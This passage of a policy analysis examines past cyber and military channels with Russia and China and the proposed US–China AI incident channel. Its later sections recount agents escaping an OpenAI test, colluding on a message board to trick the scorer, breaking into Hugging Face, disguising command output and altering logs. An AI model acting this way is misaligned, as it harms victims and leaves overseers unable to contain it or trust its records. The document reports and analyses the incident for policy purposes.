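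Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. In April, Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said Washington had announced it was closing the cyber channel (TASS, *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*). In a later interview reported by Interfax (2025), he dated the American withdrawal to March 2022. This is Russia's account, but it is plausible. Russia wanted the two countries to discuss protecting critical infrastructure, and American officials had good reason not to discuss theirs with a government that had just started a war.

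Some contact continued. TASS reported in *US maintains contact with Russia on cybersecurity issues, diplomat says* that Nathaniel Fick, who became the American ambassador for cyberspace later in 2022, said "we do maintain the channel" but gave few details. SC Media reported that REvil had reappeared.

### The maritime agreement

Godek and Elmgren take a more hopeful view of the record in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both sides see practical or strategic value in it. Their main precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, under which American and Chinese officers review dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft and discuss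 how to avoid more of them.

| Date | Maritime meetings | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | None | Doubts about the value of the talks |
| 2011 | Working group, but no annual plenary | Chinese complaints about American surveillance flights |
| December 2020 | China does not attend | Dispute over the agenda |
| August 2022 | China cancels the meetings | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
| April 2024 | Talks resume in Hawaii | Biden and Xi had met the previous November |
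| April and November 2025 | Both held | Trade tensions |
| May 2026 | Held in Honolulu | Trump had met Xi in Beijing that month |

The agreement has lasted 28 years, but contact under it has been interrupted. According to CNN (2024), the April 2024 meeting was the first since December 2021. The two governments also disagree about why one meeting did not take place. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command said in *PLA a 'No-Show' for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020) that China's absence proved that it "does not honor its agreements". China said the Americans had tried to force a meeting before the two sides had agreed on what to discuss.

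The agreement may have survived because it requires very little. Kan describes it as an arrangement "to talk about talking", with no procedure for communicating in a crisis. The first joint exercise under it, a search and rescue drill, took eight years to arrange. In 2010 the Chinese side rejected even the possibility of an accident and said that any new collision would be America's fault. China gave up little by attending or cancelling such meetings, which made them easy to call off and to resume.

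China cancelled the agreement's meetings in 2022, but the two sides met twice in 2025 despite a trade conflict that had disrupted other military contacts. The meetings had much the same design and equally low stakes in both years, so neither factor explains the difference. The subject of the dispute explains it better, because China treats Taiwan, the issue in 2022, as a question of sovereignty, while governments can bargain over tariffs. This is only one comparison, and by 2025 both leaders may simply have wanted better relations.

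The ransomware group is harder to reconcile with IAPS's argument. It had a narrow focus and had produced arrests, yet the United States left it within weeks of the invasion. But the group was only nine months old, so it is a poor test of whether meeting regularly for longer would have protected it.

The third condition, that both sides see value in the dialogue, is close to circular, since governments generally attend meetings they find valuable. Randy Schriver, a former American official, thought the maritime agreement failed this condition because China was more interested in stopping American surveillance than in making it safer.

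Good design probably helps most when governments resume contact after a break. The maritime agreement gave both sides a text and an expected meeting to return to. The cyber working group had no long history or comparable signed agreement, and the two governments replaced it with a new dialogue in 2015.

### Demands for taking part

A government that values a channel more than its rival does may have to make concessions to keep it open. Suppose a channel is worth 10 units to the United States and 2 to China. If China walks away, it loses 2 and the United States loses 10, so China can ask for a concession worth up to 10. If the channel is worth 6 to each, China loses as much as the United States by walking away. Karson and Koh likewise argue that the best protection against such demands is for both governments to see roughly equal risks.

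China has often attached demands to military talks. After suspending talks, it has blamed American "obstacles", including arms sales to Taiwan, surveillance flights, legal limits on military exchanges, and the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. At an unofficial meeting in 2008, retired Chinese officers asked retired American officers to help change some of these policies. Russia has also set terms. Khramov said in 2025 that cyber cooperation could resume on the basis of a 1999 treaty on legal assistance.

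The demands seem to have achieved little on the largest issue, arms sales to Taiwan. China suspended exchanges over one sale in October 2008, and Washington announced another in January 2010. Smaller concessions are harder to trace because governments seldom admit making them in return for a meeting.

Governments can also value talks for their own sake. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that the American and Chinese governments may both "want to talk but do nothing", for example to add an achievement to a summit statement or to look responsible. China has repeatedly suspended contacts during crises and negotiated new ones afterwards. If Washington treats each resumption as progress, China can get credit for restoring contacts that it had cut off.

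### Civilian and military hosts

Worsening relations seem to disrupt military channels most. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) observed that diplomats had settled a protocol dispute in time for a meeting in Tianjin, while attempts to restart military talks kept failing. Military talks deal with the surveillance flights and naval patrols that China wants to stop, so by taking part China can appear to accept those operations. Karson and Koh therefore recommend civilian hosts, but add that political shocks can disrupt any US–China channel.

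In these cases, civilian hosts had only a small advantage over military ones. Five of the eight measures China took in 2022 targeted civilian cooperation. In 2001 China's foreign ministry kept the American ambassador waiting, as its army did, and the US-Russian ransomware group was under the two countries' security councils rather than their armed forces. A civilian host can also lack authority over the people who caused an incident, as China's police ministry probably did when the United States complained about army hackers.

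Keeping a channel quiet may protect it more than moving it to a civilian ministry, because a government gains little by cancelling a meeting that the public hardly notices. In the 1950s, when President Eisenhower repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons, the two governments began regular talks through designated officials and continued them until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. Freeman and McFarland report that the talks may have been little more than "structured shouting matches" but are credited with reducing the risk of war at several decisive moments. However, a leader who wants an achievement to announce at a summit is unlikely to choose a quiet channel.

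## AI incident channels agreed and proposed by December 2026

The United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, that they had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. China included it in its list of the visit's results. By early December, the two governments had published almost nothing about how the channel would work. Researchers have proposed several designs. The information either government could send also depends on what AI companies are required to tell it.

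### From the May summit to the September talks

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model publicly. The Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point for reviving talks between Washington and Beijing. Anthropic set up a programme to help organisations protect their systems against models like Mythos, but it included no Chinese institutions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

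Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. According to Karson and Koh, Bessent expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks, but the first talks that both sides acknowledged came about four months later.

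In early September it was still uncertain whether they would happen. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress (CAP), a liberal think tank in Washington, mentions a press report that AI would not be discussed at all. It also describes a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television, which many observers took as a statement of Beijing's terms. The broadcaster asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition, and demanded that the United States show that any rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict Chinese models.

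On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He presented this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on AI chips, which China had long wanted to reopen, were excluded.

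China did not respond to the proposal in public. Its state news agency described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" in a report that China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. It was the first of a new series, but American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden.

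The two presidents described their aims differently that day. Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. A few hours later Xi, standing beside him, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

### The two announcements compared

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, prints the AI passages from both. The two passages are nearly identical, and each is three sentences long.

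| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
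| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Four days after the fact sheet, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the preferred term in American government documents, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

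Both governments almost certainly mean AI in general, so for now the difference in wording between the American and Chinese texts is political. But researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the American text would cover only incidents with systems that may not exist yet, while the Chinese text would cover incidents with a chatbot. This difference could make it harder for officials to draft a common notification form, because the form will have to define which systems it covers.

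The other differences are smaller. "By November" allows an earlier meeting, unlike "in November". In both texts, the coming meeting is the "next" exchange, which suggests both governments counted the September talks as the first.

The wording the two texts share matters more for the channel. Bessent had proposed that the governments notify each other, but neither text contains the word "notify" or "alert". A "communication channel" could be a telephone number that neither side is required to call. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

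China's list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries will conclude "as soon as possible". An incident involving a military AI system might belong in that channel instead, but neither government has explained how it would divide cases between the two. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make relations stable for longer.

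### November and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the next summit, in Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. He described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, a description closer to his September proposal than to the published text.

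Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, though he also spoke only of "major" military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. It is a brief item on a financial news site, so it is weak evidence of what the guardrails are. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), from the same day, suggests that the two leaders were still presenting their aims differently.

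The November round of the dialogue probably did not take place as a separate meeting. Neither government seems to have announced one by 5 December, and AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions neither a session nor the channel. The governments might count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as the round, because Bessent had said that the dialogue would advance there. But a conversation about AI between two presidents, alongside tariffs and other business, would be very different from experts comparing how they test models. The leaders' next chance to announce something is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

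There is no public agreement on which incidents would trigger a message, who would staff the channel, or whether the receiver has to answer. The closest thing to a trigger is Bessent's phrase about national security events, which was an American proposal. Finance and trade officials conducted the September talks, but they will not necessarily staff the channel. Within ten weeks of the 2015 cyber agreement, ministers had met and adopted guidelines for requests and replies, but no comparable document was public when the AI agreement was ten weeks old, in early December 2026.

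### The main designs

Karson and Koh published their proposal for IAPS soon after the May summit and called it provisional. They want an alarm line for urgent technical facts. They argue that the existing lines between the two capitals are too slow and too exposed to politics, and that they have too little AI expertise and no agreed procedures for AI. The new channel would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments.

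The proposed channel would cover dangers that both countries share, such as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and accidental effects across borders. If one state had clearly attacked the other, they would have to discuss it elsewhere. An incident would have to be a single event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly becomes less reliable would not qualify.

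Karson and Koh propose a three-tier framework that would set when each side uses the channel and how it works in each case. They base the tiers on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, but replace reporting with voluntary notification. Staff would also exchange routine messages, so that an emergency would not be their first time using the line.

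They suggest that the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main point of contact with AI developers, host the American side. A diplomat runs the American end of the nuclear risk line, with a military officer as deputy. An AI centre could similarly have a diplomat in charge and a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and is close to the political leadership. The Cyberspace Administration could also lead, so that messages reach technical staff sooner.

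Godek and Elmgren's later paper, also for IAPS, makes the alarm one part of a standing dialogue, which they model on the maritime agreement. The dialogue would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- exchanging information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
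- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases. Unlike Karson and Koh's channel, this one would have a military side. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, for example if an autonomous ship came too close to a foreign one.

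The fourth function is an advantage over an alarm line alone, because if one government ignores a notification, the other can ask why at a scheduled meeting. But a larger structure takes longer to build and includes more meetings that either side can cancel. The military subgroups are also the part most likely to stall when relations worsen.

In a Brookings commentary of July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander make the more modest proposal that government experts regularly exchange what they know about a short list of risks. These include cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure. The experts would compare how they test models for these dangers and how they keep models within safe limits. The tests would include red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

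MacCarthy and Schonander insist that they are not proposing a negotiation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the idea "parallel" action, meaning that each side does what it thinks sensible at home, whether or not the other follows. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as Bessent describes it, looks similar. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls, Chinese access to American models and China's preference for open-source models off the agenda.

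The Center for American Progress has the most ambitious plan. It wanted the September talks to address the danger that humans lose control of the most advanced models, and to discuss slowing their development, or "pacing the frontier". It suggested that American officials first give the Chinese side a technical briefing on how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer, and then take questions. It also listed five results for the two governments to aim for, which can be roughly compared with the September announcements.

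| CAP's proposed result | What the governments announced |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | A communication channel, without details |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down | None |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue due to continue in November, with no mention of pacing |
| A declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | None |
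| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | Two separate announcements that do not mention it |

The governments adopted the least demanding item and made some progress on the third. This is unsurprising, since Bessent had rejected a pause on 8 September, saying "the Chinese won't pause", and CAP did not expect a treaty. The plan Bessent described in November combines parts of the more cautious designs, with an exchange of testing methods like the one in the Brookings commentary and an alert channel like the one IAPS proposed.

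### The case against expecting much

Some of the doubts come from within the American government. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. An official with this view may accept a telephone line but is likely to resist shared definitions or reply deadlines, because these could look like a first step towards international rules.

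MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that the talks can soon produce a crisis mechanism. The analyst Paul Triolo had suggested one in which the two governments would draw red lines around cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and stolen models. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for governments that do not yet have a minimum of trust. But their objection applies more to red lines than to alerts. They also suggest that each side might promise to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened, which is close to what Karson and Koh propose.

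They also worry about who attends. At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. This year there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, one of the seven men on the Communist Party's top committee. He could speak for the leadership but would need specialists to help him discuss a malfunctioning model. This problem is worse for an incident channel, because nobody has time to find the right person in an emergency.

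The two sides may also fail to agree on definitions. The researcher Zilan Qian has found many Chinese definitions of "loss of control", and the Center for American Progress concedes that a government that wants to avoid agreeing on a definition will always find a way. Each side has also accused the other of raising safety fears to gain an advantage. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media described Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. A government that thinks this way might read a genuine notification as an attempt to slow its companies.

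Another difficulty is that a message about an AI failure also reveals information about the sender's AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have used this as an argument for the talks, saying they give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument is public, and if Chinese officials expect the Americans to study every message for signs of what Chinese models can do, they have a reason to say less.

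The rivalry between the United States and China continued alongside the talks. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, White House officials accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The meeting still went ahead, so a new restriction does not automatically stop the two countries from talking.

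Karson and Koh mainly answer the sceptics by arguing that a voluntary channel requires little of states and that a crisis is a bad time to invent one. This is a persuasive argument for setting one up. It does less to address the worry about definitions and expertise, since a channel without either could pass on a message that the receiver does not understand.

### What companies have to tell their governments

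A government cannot pass on an incident it has not heard about. Karson and Koh describe both countries' systems for reporting AI incidents as underdeveloped but would still start building the channel. The main rules differ widely in what they cover and how quickly companies must act.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Stolen or altered model weights, or loss of control, if somebody dies or is injured; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
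| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
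| China's cyber incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Cyber incidents graded "relatively major" or worse, with no separate AI category | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other companies | The sector's supervisor and the police, or the provincial cyberspace office |

The American rules on reporting AI incidents come from states. Congress has not imposed a general duty on AI developers to report incidents to the federal government. California is allowed but not required to forward reports to the federal government, and it must first give weight to trade secrets, public safety and national security. The federal government therefore depends largely on what companies choose to tell it. CAISI has agreements with several leading developers to test their models before release, and the executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework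 for cooperation with them. The administration has kept that framework secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes incident reports.

California's SB 53 also has narrow reporting triggers. It would not require a report if thieves copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, or if a model escaped its operators' control and damaged only computers. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that must be reported even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The hack of Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not have fitted any of these categories, even though the other government would want to hear about such an event.

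The European code of practice is broader and sets deadlines by type of harm. Companies that follow it must send a first report within 2 days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. They have 10 days after a death and 15 for other serious harm. American companies sell their models in Europe, so officials in Brussels could learn of a theft in California before any American authority had a right to know. But the European Union is not part of the US–China channel and has no duty to pass the report on.

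Chinese companies have to report much faster, but the rules cover damage to networks, data and the services that run on them. They would apply if an AI system took down a hospital's computers, but probably not if researchers discovered a dangerous AI ability in a laboratory. China's rules for generative AI services separately require providers to report illegal content, which serves a different purpose.

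According to Karson and Koh, China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has raised "technological loss of control" as a concern. Such a plan assigns responsibility for responding, but it does not by itself require a company to describe what went wrong inside a model.

The Chinese government will often learn of a disruption within hours, through a reporting system that also informs the Cyberspace Administration, one of the likely hosts of a channel. The American government may know more about its companies' models through testing and informal contacts, but it has no comparable right to prompt reports. If the two governments promised to notify each other within a day, the American government would have to rely on voluntary reports from companies or would first need a law with a much shorter deadline than California's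 15 days.

Both governments would also have to decide how much of a company's report to send abroad. A full description of a failure could reveal how a model works or how to get past its safeguards. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of California's public records for similar reasons. A company might also include less detail if it expected its report to reach Beijing.

### Wider efforts

Leaders of American AI companies have asked for something broader than a bilateral channel. On 23 September Amodei told the UN Security Council that governments should start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They should then develop ways to verify compliance, followed by a global alert system. At the same meeting, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared incident reporting. The United States has opposed global rules for AI.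 China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has worked on a common way to describe AI incidents. Its report *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 items for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. They include the harm, its severity, the people affected and the AI system involved. The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, from a hazard, in which it plausibly could. Stolen model weights that nobody has yet misused would normally be a hazard, so a channel limited to incidents in the OECD's sense would not cover them.

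The framework is voluntary and mainly helps governments compare cases and see patterns over time. It does not give officials a contact for emergencies. But Karson and Koh suggest that the United States and China could create a standard notification form by drawing on the framework and two American efforts, the AI Incident Database and the AI harm classification framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Unlike the United States, China does not belong to the OECD, so it might prefer a form it had helped to write.

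On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. If the signatories keep their promise, OpenAI could tell France about an accident directly, but China would still depend on the American government deciding to share the news.

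## What the cyber record predicts for sharing AI incidents

Neither Washington nor Beijing has said which AI incidents it would report to the other. The cyber record gives some basis for a forecast, because the three things that limited cyber channels also apply to AI incidents, some kinds more than others. In the table below, "notify" means a government sends its rival a private message within a week of learning about an incident, while neither has suspended contact. The odds are rough judgements.

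| Kind of incident | Dispute over who was responsible | What a message would reveal | Exposure to politics | Would a government notify its rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Small, unless one side suspects the other of sheltering them | Which model they used and how they got past its safeguards | Moderate | About 1 in 2 if they threaten both countries |
| Loss of control | The sender may know the origin, but the receiver may suspect a cover story | What the model can do and which controls failed | Moderate | About 1 in 3 if the system has reached the rival's networks, 1 in 20 if it has not |
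| Theft of model weights | Large, because the rival is an obvious suspect | That the model exists and how the thieves got in | High | About 1 in 5 if criminals clearly did it, close to zero if the rival is a suspect |
| Flaw in a model or its safeguards | Small | How to misuse the model, until the developer fixes it | Low | About 1 in 10 before a fix; afterwards the developer has often published it anyway |
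| Use by a state | Very large | Intelligence sources, or the sender's own operation | High | Close to zero; a public accusation is more likely |

Two governments share information most readily when a third party threatens both. American and Chinese police found it easiest to cooperate against botnets and fraud, and Russia arrested members of a ransomware gang after an American request. Terrorists using AI to design a pathogen would be a similar common enemy. The odds that a government would share such an incident are still only even, because it would have to admit that somebody had got past a model's safeguards. It might also not know about the incident, since a developer cannot see what a group does with a model it has downloaded and runs on its own computers. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some influence campaigns left no signal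 in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them.

States are least likely to share information when they suspect the receiver or when the message would reveal their own capabilities. The United States asked China about Boyusec and Russia about election hacking, and got no useful answer from either. A government that suspected Beijing of stealing a model's weights would expect the same, and asking would alert the thieves. A flaw in a model's safeguards doesn't raise the question of guilt, but an intelligence agency may want to keep it for its own use, as it might with a software flaw. Someone who finds such a flaw does better to tell the developer, as Chen did with Log4j.

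The two forecasts for loss of control differ so much because a government gains little by hiding something its rival will discover anyway. If an American system escapes its operators inside an American data centre, the US government can stay silent without immediate consequences, but once the system is on Chinese computers, Chinese investigators have evidence too.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment it thought was isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request.

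*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common purpose in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An unreleased model did nearly all of this, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

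Suppose the victim had been a Chinese company and everything else had happened on the same days. The dates and events below come from OpenAI's technical report, and the last column is conjecture.

| July 2026 | What happened | What the governments would have known |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into the victim's production systems | Beijing might hear from the victim within hours of its noticing |
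| 16 July | The victim announces the intrusion | Beijing knows that an AI system did it, but not whose |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to strange activity on its own systems | Nothing new |
| 20 July | OpenAI compares evidence with the victim and sees the connection | Washington knows if OpenAI tells it |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Both know |

Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous AI system had run from start to finish, with more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company did not know which model was behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of what its agents were doing. OpenAI had already missed a chance to look closer on 27 June, when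 an alert led its staff to agents in the same kind of test that were using a message board and probing the internal network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

For about a week, the Chinese government would have known about the attack while the US government had nothing to report. A promise to notify within 24 hours would not have shortened this delay, because nobody in the United States yet understood what had happened.

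The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing what each had found. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had left on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. A Chinese company might have needed its government's permission for that conversation, or might not have trusted the caller.

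Chinese investigators could instead have found the OpenAI server's name before OpenAI suspected anything. Beijing would then have sent the first message, asking about the server. American officials, knowing nothing, might have denied that any American organisation was involved, and three days later they would have looked like liars. The right answer would have been that they did not know and would ask the company. A channel designed only for notifications would not cover this case, because the victim's government needs to speak first.

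### What a useful warning would contain

By 20 July an American message could have helped a Chinese victim if it contained:

- the name of the company whose system did it, and a statement that nobody had ordered the attack
- the dates of the intrusion
- the accounts, addresses and stolen credentials that the agents had used, so that the victim could search for them and cancel them
- what the agents had copied or changed
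- whether the system had stopped, and how sure the developer was
- an engineer whom the victim could contact.

The fifth item is easy to get wrong. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and reported by the 23rd that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved. On the 29th it shut down another version from the same family, which it had since found. An American official who told Beijing on the 20th that everything had been shut down would have been mistaken, so a good first message would separate what the developer has checked from what it only hopes is true.

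The victim could see most of this for itself. An explanation of why it happened would reveal much more. It would tell Beijing that OpenAI had an unreleased model trained for persistence and for working in groups, that the model could find unknown software flaws, and that several layers of isolation and monitoring had failed to contain it. A rival developer could learn what is possible, and a spy could learn where to look for weaknesses.

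Yet OpenAI published all of it five weeks later, in 37 pages. Companies may therefore be more open about an accident than intelligence agencies are about an intrusion, at least once the victim has gone public. The US government might not have let the same explanation go to Beijing in July, before OpenAI had finished repairing its systems.

### Accident or attack

Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe the explanation. The earlier reasoning about denials implies that it should give most weight to evidence an attacker would find hard to fake or be unlikely to offer.

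Some of that evidence would be in the victim's own records. The agents were looking for test material and information about scoring, which are odd targets for a spy agency. An unprompted admission would also be strong evidence, since an attacker nobody has identified has no obvious reason to name itself. It would be weaker evidence if Chinese investigators had already found the OpenAI server's name and Washington knew they had.

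The agents' own logs are weaker evidence. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, but Greenblatt reports that in more than 7 per cent of them an agent deliberately made a command's output look different from what it was. In all the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying out the method in ways that were easy to notice. Agents altered some activity logs too, though the investigators saw no successful change to the records the transcripts came from. A suspicious government would also object that a company can edit its own files.

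The outside investigation would not have settled the matter either. According to the opening of METR's report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI for six days and looked mostly at one week of activity. They took no payment and noted where OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. Commenters on LessWrong, under the post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, still objected that the investigators could not run the main model and had relied on GPT-5.6, which had itself taken part, to read the transcripts. One argued that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI controlled access and redactions. Chinese officials would have had all these doubts, as well as doubts about the investigators' nationality.

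METR has since asked for more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. This would make an explanation much more convincing, but the US government would be very unlikely to let Chinese experts run an unreleased American model. The Chinese government could probably have satisfied itself that the agents were after test answers, but it would have found it much harder to rule out that an American agency had secretly used the access they opened.

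### Lawsuits and the company's silence

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and take any profits it made from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI answered that it had been transparent and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 that demanded more transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition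 Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

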